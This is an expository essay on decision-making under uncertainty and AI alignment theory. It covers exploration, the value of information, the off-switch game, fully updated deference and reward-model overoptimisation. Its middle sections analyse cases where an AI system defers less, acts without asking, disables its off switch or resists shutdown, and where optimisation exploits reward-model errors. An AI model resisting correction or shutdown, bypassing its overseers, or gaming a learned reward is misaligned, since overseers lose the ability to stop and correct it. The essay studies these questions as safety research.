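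The usual remedy is to experiment. *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control* (2020) notes that an agent that always acts on its estimate can fail to learn a linear system, but that adding random noise that gradually dies away is enough to prevent this. That is why Mania and colleagues needed noisy actions for their √T result.

Even an agent that plans perfectly over its beliefs may stop learning too soon to find the best option. Keskin and Zeevi trace this result to Michael Rothschild's 1974 work on choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. An agent that discounts future rewards eventually expects to lose more reward by testing again than it would gain from the information. It may then settle on the wrong option, but only after weighing the value of further testing, which an agent that treats its estimate as certain never does.

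### When varied situations do the exploring

Deliberate experiments can be expensive or unethical, so it is useful to know when an agent can do without them. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) considers an agent that treats a series of people. The agent sees some features of each person, chooses a treatment and observes the result of that treatment only. A greedy agent always chooses the treatment with the highest estimated reward.

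In the simplest version, each person has one feature x, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and treatment i gives an average reward of βᵢ × x. With two treatments, the one with the higher estimated β looks better when x = +1, and the other when x = −1. The greedy agent therefore tries both about equally often, however wrong its estimates are.

Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity. Whatever the current estimates are, the people for whom each treatment looks best must vary enough in every feature to reveal that treatment's effects. With two treatments and some standard assumptions, they prove that the greedy agent's total shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true effects grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve. Without the condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of people.

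Both restrictions matter. If a third treatment has an estimated β between those of the other two, it never looks best for any patient, so the greedy agent will never try it, even if its true β is the highest. The condition also fails if a treatment can be better or worse for everyone by a fixed amount, which is common in practice. An unlucky start could then make one treatment look worse for every patient, and the agent would stop using it.

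Their *Greedy-First* algorithm checks for this problem. It begins greedily and measures how much data each option has in its least-explored combination of features. If that amount grows too slowly for any option, the algorithm switches to a standard method that explores. This achieves the logarithmic rate with any number of options, but it can lead to unnecessary experiments. An option that is worse for everyone will always cause a switch, because a good policy seldom chooses it.

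Greedy choice also seems to do well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Alberto Bietti and others in which a greedy algorithm beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of 524 datasets. This is encouraging where inputs are varied and options are few, but a language model has very many possible responses to each prompt, so varied prompts alone don't ensure that it tries the good ones. A KL penalty can help by keeping its responses varied.

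Random disturbances can play the same role as varied patients. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) studies linear systems in which the agent already knows most of the structure and has only a few parameters left to learn. If the disturbances reveal those parameters under both the initial controller and the best one, the agent doesn't need to add noise. Over a substantial range of run lengths T, its total loss is much smaller than that of an agent that starts from scratch, whose loss grows as √T.

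### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Future learning can matter even when the agent's actions have no effect on it. Imagine an option worth either +11 or −9, with equal probability, that the agent can't undo once it has taken it. Taking it now is worth 1 on average, and refusing it is worth 0. If news will reveal the true value one step later, the agent can wait and take the option only if it is worth +11. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth

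0.9 × (0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.95

An agent that treats the mean of 1 as certain values the option at 1 now and 0.9 later, so it takes the option immediately and gives up 3.95 in expected value.

Waiting can be better than acting immediately even when the news is unlikely to arrive at any given step. If the chance of it arriving is 10 per cent at each step, waiting is worth about 2.6, and waiting remains better as long as the chance is above about 2.5 per cent. But if the agent can learn the option's value only by taking it, waiting achieves nothing.

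This failure differs from the ones above because the agent's actions have no dual effect on the news. Linear-quadratic control avoids this failure because the controller can adjust its action at every step, so acting now never rules out a good response later. If the agent could cancel the option for free when bad news arrived, it would also have no reason to wait, and taking the option immediately would be worth 5.5.

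An agent can also move towards a choice without committing to it. In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) place an agent on a line with a known reward of 1 at one end and an uncertain reward at the other. The agent receives noisy readings of the uncertain reward at fixed times and is penalised for both time and movement. They compute the best plan numerically for each combination of the agent's position and the mean and variance of its belief about the uncertain reward.

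In one example with three readings, the estimated reward is 1.10 after both the first and second readings, but the variance halves between them and the best movement changes. The agent also holds back from the uncertain reward, although it has time to reach it before the third reading. A controller that uses only its position and the mean cannot reproduce this plan. If the second reading instead raises the estimate to 1.90, the agent goes straight to the uncertain reward. After the last reading, the agent needs the mean but not the variance, which agrees with the averaging theorem.

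The best plan can even lead away from the option that currently looks better. In another example, readings become more accurate as the agent approaches the uncertain reward. The first reading slightly favours the known reward, but the agent moves towards the uncertain one to get a better second reading, which shows that it is slightly more valuable. When accuracy is the same everywhere, the agent starts towards the known reward instead. The same second reading then raises its estimate of the uncertain reward to 1.01, slightly above the known reward, but the difference is too small to justify turning back. These calculations assume a single uncertain reward and a noise model that the agent knows exactly, so they show that such detours can be optimal but give little indication of how often they are worthwhile in practice.

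Waiting does have a limit. If every reading has standard deviation σ, one more reading after the first j can raise the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

Wang and colleagues prove that further readings are worthless once the possible gain from another reading is no more than the penalty for waiting for one reading minus the highest penalty for going straight to the better-looking reward. The result applies only when the waiting penalty is the larger of the two. In their example, σ is 0.5, the penalty for waiting for each reading is 0.05, and the penalty for reaching a reward is at most about 0.025. The possible gain from another reading is about 0.027 after seven readings and 0.024 after eight, so the agent can ignore any readings after the eighth.

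## Asking, waiting for instructions and deferring

An agent probes when it acts on the world to learn about it. When the agent is unsure what people want, it can often ask them instead. A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the agent's plan by enough to outweigh the burden of asking. The same calculation can give an agent a reason to let people overrule it or switch it off.

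### What an answer is worth

The value of information is

average over possible answers of (value of the best plan given that answer) − value of the best plan now

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A robot, Rob, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, and not booking is worth 0. The mean value of booking is 10, so Rob should book if he can't ask her.

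Suppose Rob can ask Alice whether the booking is worth more than 20 to her. She says yes with probability 0.4, and the booking is then worth 40 on average. If she says no, it is worth −10 on average, so Rob doesn't book. Asking first is worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 0 = 16, and booking without asking is worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × (−10) = 10, so the value of information is 6.

For an ideal agent with free information, this value is never negative. Rob could ignore the answer and book anyway, which would still be worth 10 on average. Choosing the better action after each answer can't do worse on average. I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967.

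Asking has no value if no possible answer would change the plan. Rob gains nothing by asking whether the booking is worth more than 50. The booking is worth 55 on average after a yes and 5 after a no, so he books either way.

A single answer can still lower the value Rob expects. When Alice says that the booking is worth less than 20, that value falls from 10 to 0. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, point out that the agent should compare its new plan with its old one under the new belief, rather than count this fall as a loss. Not booking is worth 0 and booking is now worth −10, so the answer has gained Rob 10. Both measures average 6 over the two answers, but the gain from comparing plans is never negative for any answer.

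Their method estimates the expected gain from each possible question and asks the best one if its gain exceeds the penalty for asking. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid of nine squares and was equally unsure of the reward in each. The method chose a question about a square that the agent could enter or avoid, so the answer could affect its route. This question raised the agent's later return by 1.23 on average, compared with 0.85 for a random question. The method is optimal only if the agent can ask a single question and then keeps to one plan, but the agent can use it repeatedly as an approximation.

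### Choosing what to do while waiting

People may take time to answer, and the agent must do something in the meantime. In their 2012 work on delayed answers, Cohn and colleagues choose the question and the waiting behaviour together. The value of a pair is

expected reward while waiting + expected value of the best plan after the answer − cost of asking

The middle term is discounted for the delay, and it depends on the agent's state when the answer arrives. For example, advice about which part to fit is useless if the agent has already fitted one and can't remove it.

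For each question, the algorithm calculates the value of every situation the agent might be in when the answer arrives, averaged over the possible answers. It treats this average as a final reward, so choosing how to act while waiting becomes an ordinary planning problem. It then picks the question with the highest total. The calculation assumes that the agent will ask no more questions, but the agent can repeat it after each answer.

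Cohn and colleagues tested the algorithm on an agent that configures a machine for a user. The agent chooses one of three types for each of the machine's three components and can't change a choice once it's made. It receives a penalty of 0.2 for every step before the machine is complete, and an answer takes two steps to arrive. Over 180 trials, the algorithm did best. It tended to ask about a component whose best type was unclear and to configure the more certain ones while it waited. An agent that picked the best question for its original plan, but didn't change that plan while waiting, did worse. This agent sometimes had to pass over a more useful question because it would have configured the component before the answer came.

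An agent that always stood still until the answer arrived did worst, even compared with one that never asked. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting two steps incurs penalties of 0.38 and reduces the value of everything afterwards by 19 per cent. If the agent's original plan has a value of 2, standing still is worthwhile only if the answer raises the value of the remaining plan to about 2.94 or more. Pausing is therefore not always the cautious choice, although it might have been the best one here if the irreversible losses had been larger.

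The averaging theorem also saves computation, because the agent can treat beliefs with similar mean rewards as one. Grouping them this way gave nearly the same performance with about 30 per cent of the computation.

### Why uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious

People often expect an agent that is unsure of its goal to act conservatively. Michael Cohen, in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, argues that this intuition is really about an agent that expects to learn. By the averaging theorem, an agent that expects to learn nothing more acts on the mean reward, however unsure it is. Cohen suggests measuring what the agent expects to learn instead:

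expected information gain = average over future observations of KL(later belief ‖ current belief)

This is a better guide than uncertainty, but four questions Rob could ask show that it isn't the same as the value of information.

| Question to Alice | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking worth more than 50? | 0.33 | 0 |
| More than 20? | 0.67 | 6 |
| More than 10? | 0.69 | 7.5 |
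| More than 0? | 0.67 | 8 |

The most informative question is one whose two answers Rob thinks equally likely, but the most valuable question is whether Alice wants the booking. Even if Rob knew the booking's exact value, he would book only if that value was positive, so knowing all her preferences would help him no more than that one answer.

Expected information gain also runs out. An agent that starts with ten equally likely candidates for the true reward function can expect to gain at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats, of information about which is correct over its lifetime. Cohen therefore worries that the agent must understand the true reward function fairly well by the time it stops learning. Rohin Shah replied that the agent needn't identify the best policy exactly. For example, a household robot can clean often enough without finding the ideal schedule.

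### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the value of information to an agent that a person may want to stop. The robot wants to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what an action is worth to them. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act immediately, perhaps by disabling its off switch, and receive the action's unknown value U.
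- It can switch itself off and receive 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0.

A rational person who knows U allows the action only when U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), and the robot's incentive to wait is

average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

The gain from deferring can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the hotel example, Alice approves the booking with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Deferring to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking immediately.

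If Rob treats the estimate of 10 as exact, he is sure Alice will approve. Deferring then appears to be worth 10, the same as booking, so he sees no gain in it. If he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance she will refuse by mistake, deferring appears to be worth only 9.9, and he books without asking. If he uses his full belief instead of the single estimate, deferring is worth 17.74 even when Alice makes the wrong choice 1 per cent of the time.

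The incentive depends on a link between the person's decision and the action's value. If Alice approved at random 60 per cent of the time, deferring would be worth only 6, and Rob would have no reason to preserve the off switch.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating that uncertainty would give the robot a stronger incentive to defer, but it made the robot less useful in the simulations, especially when the robot had more actions to choose from.

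### When people make mistakes

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that a robot may have good reason not to defer to someone who chooses badly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Let p be the probability that the action is beneficial, G its average benefit if so, and L its average harm otherwise. Acting without asking is better than deferring when

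p × G × (chance of blocking a good action) > (1 − p) × L × (chance of blocking a bad action)

The left side is the benefit lost to mistaken refusals, and the right side is the harm that correct refusals prevent. The condition printed in the paper's corollary omits a term and could never hold, but this version follows from the expected values in the proof. Mistaken approvals alone never justify bypassing a person, because the robot would have taken those actions anyway.

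In the original example, Alice would have to be wrong more than 31 per cent of the time before Rob should book without asking. Neth instead lets the value of booking range from −10 to 90. Deferring to a rational Alice is then worth 40.5, slightly more than the 40 from booking immediately, and an error rate of 1.2 per cent is enough to make booking better. People misspeak, mislead and deceive themselves, so an error rate that high is easy to believe.

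Neth also uses this case to separate deferring from learning. If Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 39.7. If Rob can hear her answer and then decide for himself, he expects 40, because he will book even if she refuses. A refusal raises the probability that she dislikes the hotel from 10 to 84 per cent, but the booking is still worth 2.8 on average. Good's theorem guarantees that Rob will be willing to hear a free answer, but not that he will obey it.

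If Rob's belief is accurate, Alice does better on average when he ignores her. Neth objects that the off-switch game was meant to protect people when the designer couldn't specify the right goal, but it now seems to need the right prior. A robot that is confident enough might carry out an irreversible plan without asking, such as Russell's example of a climate change remedy that turns the sky orange.

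The formula gives some protection when the stakes are high. Suppose a robot believes a plan has a 99.9 per cent chance of being worth 40 and a 0.1 per cent chance of being worth −10,000. The robot should still defer unless the person's error rate is above 20 per cent. A robot whose belief leaves out the large loss is more dangerous.

### When an agent might refuse free information

Good's proof also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its belief correctly. Neth doubts that real agents will satisfy either condition. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may refuse evidence because it might be misleading. A developer might choose such a theory to match people's dislike of risk.

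Updating correctly is also hard, and even approximating it can be computationally intractable. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an agent that is unsure how it will update can rationally refuse free and relevant information. With values between −10 and 90, for instance, Rob should avoid asking if he expects to misread Alice's answer, and act on the misreading, more than 1.2 per cent of the time.

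These arguments show that deference can fail, but not how often. Neth thinks people who want a proof of safety must supply the missing argument, which seems fair, since a single failure could be catastrophic. For everyday uses, a small chance of updating badly matters only when the value of asking is also small.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has written code to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is an old or a new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

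| Operating system | Value of running old-type code | Value of running new-type code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which type of code it has written. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which has an expected value of 1. The expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old-type code without asking and asks only about new-type code. The assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

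If the assistant could explain which type of code it had written, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an expected value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed. Partial improvements are less reliable. Garber and colleagues give an example in which the assistant asks less often when the user is told the exact version number instead of only its first digit, and they prove that letting the assistant send more messages can also make it defer less often.

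In these examples, the assistant bypasses the user because doing so serves the user better. Garber and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the payoffs capture everything the user cares about. The results therefore count against using an agent's willingness to defer to measure how well it serves people, and against assuming that a helpful agent will always be easy to stop.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

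So far, Rob has had only one way to find out what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, with other sources of information, a robot might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. If Rob could learn the booking's value from Alice's old hotel reviews, he could book only when it was positive. That would also be worth 18, without the risk of a mistaken refusal.

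*Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns this into a general objection. Suppose an agent considers two goals equally likely and can achieve a value of 1 on either, but not both. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5. If people would achieve 0.7 on the right goal after switching it off, the agent prefers being switched off to acting now. But it would rather stay on, learn the right goal from people and then pursue it, which is worth 1. Once the agent has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

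Any uncertainty that remains at that point doesn't help, because the agent will act on the average. If the average is badly wrong, people will want to stop the agent, but it will no longer have a reason to let them.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself an action, and that the agent would ask permission to observe unless doing so was sure to be harmless. He also thought the agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the true one. Even then, if the prior included a goal only 0.1 per cent different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value.

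Yudkowsky answered that the agent stops learning once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He believes that under any rule anyone can currently write down, its average goal will be far from human values by then.

Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent is reasonable only if the two goals nearly agree about every outcome, including those a powerful agent would seek out. A reward function can match the true one almost everywhere and still give lava the wrong weight. Russell's first reply is stronger, but it works only while the agent thinks people might object for a reason it hasn't yet learned.

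### A belief that excludes the truth

Ivan Vendrov argues in *Updated Deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment* that the underlying problem is a bad prior. If the candidate goals include the true one and the agent's beliefs are accurate, the agent is probably right when it thinks that being switched off would be bad for people. Paul Christiano agreed in a comment that much depends on the prior. But many researchers want an agent that accepts correction because they doubt that anyone can write down a procedure that learns the right values, and making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't remove the need for such a procedure.

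Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programmer's mistake can stop advice from changing an agent's plan. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A person knows the risky action's true value and can advise the agent. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error makes the agent believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty agent is still uncertain and still learns from advice, but it prefers the risky action under both possibilities, so the value of information is zero.

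A faulty agent and a disastrous action occur together 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No run of the game can earn more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the agent also treats a shutdown order as advice.

Shah reached a similar view in a comment on Cohen's post. It is hard to guarantee that the candidate goals include the true one. To learn from people, the agent must also assume how likely each human action would be under each goal, and these likelihoods are hard to specify. If someone solved both problems, Shah would be content for the agent to maximise expected utility, even though it would stop people from switching it off. The agent would be "aligned but not corrigible", where a corrigible agent is one that accepts correction.

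This rebuts the claim that such an agent must be harmful, but people still need a way to stop an agent when they can't tell whether both problems have been solved. Carey's first remedy is to program the agent to obey every order to shut down. The person can then recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the switch if it can find a way to.

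Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large, even an agent that works correctly shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward matches what the agent would have expected to earn by continuing, a bonus of only 0.01 for avoiding the switch is enough to make the agent avoid it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The agent would also need a slight incentive to keep the module in place. Carey considers such a system feasible but doesn't construct one.

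## How optimisation selects the errors in a learned reward

An agent that can't ask or experiment further has to choose using the scores it already has. The option with the highest score is likely to be one whose score is too high. So even if the errors average zero over all the options, they don't for the option the agent picks. The problem gets worse as the number of options grows, and as optimisation moves away from the behaviour that people compared to train the reward.

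### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent must choose among 100 options that are all worth 0. It has an independent estimate of each, with Gaussian errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, it expects to gain about 2.5 on average but gains nothing. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The average gap between the highest estimate and the true value grows with the number of options, from 0.85 with three to 1.54 with ten and about 3.9 with 10,000.

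Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment can't be negative if every estimate is unbiased. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. Then

estimate of W − value of W ≥ estimate of W − value of B ≥ estimate of B − value of B

The first step holds because B is worth at least as much as W, and the second holds because W has the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero, so the first expression must average at least zero. The proof works for error distributions of any shape, whether or not the errors are independent.

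Clear differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, the agent picks the best one 73 per cent of the time. The 2006 article put the average disappointment at 0.22, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54. The old figure matches the result of subtracting the best option's value from the winning estimate, even when the agent picked a worse option.

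The agent can still choose well when the curse makes its forecast wrong. In the example with 100 worthless options, it loses nothing by taking the winner, because no other option is better. If a guaranteed reward of 1 had also been available, the inflated forecast would have led the agent to pass it up.

### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose the true values v follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each estimate x equals v plus an error with variance σ². Apart from a constant, the log-probability of v given x is

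−(v − m)² / (2τ²) − (x − v)² / (2σ²)

This is quadratic in v, so the belief about v is Gaussian and peaks at its mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives

posterior mean of v = m + k × (x − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The shrinkage factor k is the share of an estimate's lead over the average that the agent should believe. If errors vary as much as true values do, k is one half. With 100 options, a mean of 0 and both variances equal to 1, the highest estimate averages about 3.5, while the true value of that option averages about 1.8.

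When the shrinkage factor k is the same for every option, shrinkage corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an agent picks one response from 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar ones. The errors in the scores have standard deviation 0.5 for familiar responses and 3 for unfamiliar ones. True values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, so k is 0.8 for the familiar responses and 0.1 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest raw score almost always belongs to an unfamiliar response. That score averages 7.1, but the response's true value averages only 0.7. An agent that shrinks the scores first usually picks a familiar response, worth about 2.0 on average.

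### Why a correct posterior mean escapes

An unbiased estimate is correct on average if we hold the true value fixed and let the data vary. A posterior mean is correct on average if we hold the data fixed and let the true value vary. The difference matters because the agent uses the data to choose. Once we fix the data, we have also fixed the choice, so

average true value of the chosen option, given the data = posterior mean of the chosen option

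This holds for any data and any number of options, so it also holds on average over all the data the agent might have seen. If we instead fix the true values, the choice still depends on the errors, and the agent tends to choose options with positive errors.

Maximum likelihood does not shrink scores towards a prior mean. Suppose people compare each of 100 responses four times with the same reference response, and all the responses are as good as the reference. About six of the 100 will win all four comparisons by luck, and maximum likelihood gives each of them an infinite score. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean score for each of them is about 1.1.

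Even 1.1 is too high, because the prior included differences in quality that these responses don't have. In general, a posterior mean avoids the curse only if the prior is right. In the earlier example with 100 options and both variances equal to 1, an agent that believed the true values had a variance of 4 would multiply its estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and would expect 2.8 from an option worth 1.8.

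An agent can sometimes estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the scores. The scores in that example have a variance of 2, so an agent that knows the errors have a variance of 1 can infer that the true values also have a variance of 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one from a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior this way. This is harder for a reward model, because the agent also needs to know how large the errors are on unusual responses, where it has the least data.

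### How far the error can grow

Training a language model usually shifts probability between responses instead of picking one from a fixed list. We can still limit how much the optimised policy π benefits from errors in the reward model. Let e be the learned reward of a response minus its true reward, and let w be the probability ratio π / π_ref for that response. The gain from optimisation is the average reward under π minus the average under π_ref. Then

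estimated gain − true gain = (average of e under π) − (average of e under π_ref) = average under π_ref of (w − 1) × e

The average of w − 1 under π_ref is zero, so we can subtract the mean error ē from e without changing the result. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Taking all averages under π_ref, we get

|estimated gain − true gain| ≤ √(average of (w − 1)²) × √(average of (e − ē)²) = √(2χ²) × standard deviation of e

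The 2 cancels the factor of ½ in our definition of chi-squared.

For best-of-N, the multiplier is at most (N − 1)/√(2N − 1), or 11.3 for 256 candidates. The distribution of the errors determines how close the overestimate comes to this limit. The table gives the overestimate of the gain as a multiple of the error's standard deviation. The Gaussian column assumes that all responses are equally good. The last column assumes that the reward model is wrong about only one response in N, by the same amount each time, and scores those responses highest.

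| Candidates (N) | Upper limit | Gaussian errors | One response in N is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 256 | 11.3 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| 4,096 | 45.2 | 3.6 | 40.4 |

Going from 256 to 4,096 candidates makes little difference to the overestimate when the errors are Gaussian, but multiplies it by four when the errors are rare and large. Two reward models with the same average squared error can therefore behave very differently under strong optimisation. The distribution of the errors also affects how well a KL penalty works.

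### An accurate model that fails under optimisation

Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0. The reward model scores all of them correctly except for one unusual kind, which makes up one in 10,000 responses and is worth 0 but scores 1.1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.011, and a test on 1,000 random responses has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of these unusual ones.

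Best-of-N picks an unusual response whenever one appears among the candidates. This happens 0.1 per cent of the time with 12 candidates, 2.5 per cent with 256, 63 per cent with 10,000 and 99 per cent with 50,000. About a dozen candidates is best here, because by then the agent has almost certainly found a good response and further candidates only add opportunities for error.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this can happen at any scale. They use ε for the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses. For any sufficiently large N and any ε up to ¼, there is a problem in which best-of-N loses roughly √N × ε compared with a good policy, ignoring logarithms. For 256 candidates, √N is 16, compared with the exact multiplier of 11.3.

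Drawing more candidates makes the agent more likely to find a good response, but also more likely to find one the model badly overrates. The best number of candidates, N, depends on the prompt and on errors the developer can't see. Even with the best N, the loss can be about ε^(2/3) instead of ε. If ε is 0.001, that is a loss of about 0.01, ten times the error. Huang, Block and colleagues avoid this by using a separate setting to control caution, an approach discussed later under pessimism.

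No method can remove the need for coverage. Let C be the coverage coefficient of the good policy the agent is trying to match. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any method, and any achievable value of C from 16 upwards, there is a case where the loss is at least

¼ × √C × ε

If C is 400 and ε is 0.02, this is 0.1, five times the error. The good policy relies on responses that the reference policy seldom produces, so the learned reward can have a low average error over the reference policy's responses and still be inaccurate on the ones that matter. Data on those responses would help, but more computation doesn't.

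### When more comparisons don't help maximum likelihood

Coverage can also fail because people compare the wrong pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four actions whose rewards depend on two unknown numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, with true values of −1 and 0.1.

| Action | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
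| a₁ | θ₁ + θ₂ | −0.9 |
| a₂ | θ₁ | −1 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | θ₂ | 0.1 |

People compare a₁ with a₂ many times, and a₂ with a₃ only once. Action a₂ is worse than a₃, but under the Bradley–Terry model it has a 27 per cent chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood makes θ₁ positive, so a₁ looks better than a₄. The agent then takes a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 compared with a₄.

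Comparing a₁ and a₂ more times doesn't correct this, because θ₁ cancels out of their difference. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many such comparisons the agent collects. When there are many comparisons, the expected loss is about 0.27.

The pessimistic version judges each plan by the lowest reward that is reasonably consistent with the data. One comparison can't rule out a strongly negative θ₁, so the agent avoids a₁ and a₂. The value of a₄ depends only on θ₂, which the comparisons between a₁ and a₂ measure well. The loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, although nobody compared a₄ with anything. Here the data need to cover only the features that determine an action's reward, not the action itself.

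This is strong evidence against relying on maximum likelihood, but it doesn't show that the posterior mean is a mistake. If the prior for θ₁ is symmetric around zero, an agent that uses the posterior mean also takes a₁ after the unlucky comparison, because one win is weak evidence that θ₁ is positive. That choice is right on average over the prior, although it is wrong for the values in the example. Pessimism gives a guarantee that holds with high probability whatever the true values are.

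The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For rewards that aren't linear in the unknown parameters, Zhu and colleagues can bound the estimation error only with a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they leave open how to remove it.

### Scoring responses in advance or comparing candidates

Best-of-N normally uses a reward function trained before the candidates are generated. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proves that learning a score in advance and then optimising it can fail even when choosing a good response is easy. In the paper's setting, every response is either good or bad, and the learned score must be 0 or 1.

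In the example, each prompt has a list of numbered responses and a hidden cutoff. Responses up to the cutoff are good, and the rest are bad. The reference policy produces only the last good response and the first bad one, with equal probability. The cutoffs for old prompts give no information about the cutoff for a new one.

Suppose both responses are among the candidates. The agent is certain to choose correctly only if the score drops from 1 to 0 exactly at the cutoff. If the two scores are equal, it has to guess. If there are 2p equally likely cutoffs, the chance of choosing correctly is

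½ + (score of the first response on the list − score of the last) / (4p)

because the scores in between cancel out. With 101 responses on the list, p is 50 and the chance is at most 50.5 per cent, whatever score the agent has learned. Hanneke and colleagues give the limit as exactly one half, which overlooks the small final term.

Yet the agent could succeed every time without knowing which responses are good, by taking the lower-numbered candidate. Wherever the cutoff is, that response is at least as good as the other.

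Hanneke and colleagues turn this into a general method. The agent learns to compare two responses from training pairs in which exactly one is good. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and chooses the one with the most wins. Suppose at least one candidate is good, B are bad, and the agent correctly judges every pair that contains one of each. Each good candidate then wins at least B comparisons. A bad candidate can beat only other bad ones, so it wins at most B − 1 and is never chosen.

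The agent also needs enough candidates to include a good one. If the reference policy produces a good response at least 20 per cent of the time, 19 candidates are enough for the method to fail at most 5 per cent of the time, given sufficient training data. In the proof by Hanneke and colleagues, the amount of data required grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. They also prove that learning is possible if and only if there is a limit to how many separate pairs of responses the possible reward functions can rank in every combination of ways.

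Pessimism solves the cutoff example but fails in another. On every prompt except one, the first of two responses is good and the second may be good or bad. On the exceptional prompt, the second is good and the first may be good or bad, and the agent doesn't know which prompt that is. A pessimistic agent gives a response a score of 1 only if it is good under every reward function still possible. On a new prompt, either response could be bad, so both score 0 and the agent has no basis for choosing. An agent that always takes the first response would be wrong on one prompt at most.

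These results concern reward models that score each response 0 or 1, but most reward models give real-valued scores. In the cutoff example, scoring each response as minus its number would solve the problem immediately. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether real-valued scores are enough in general.

### Features that the reward leaves out

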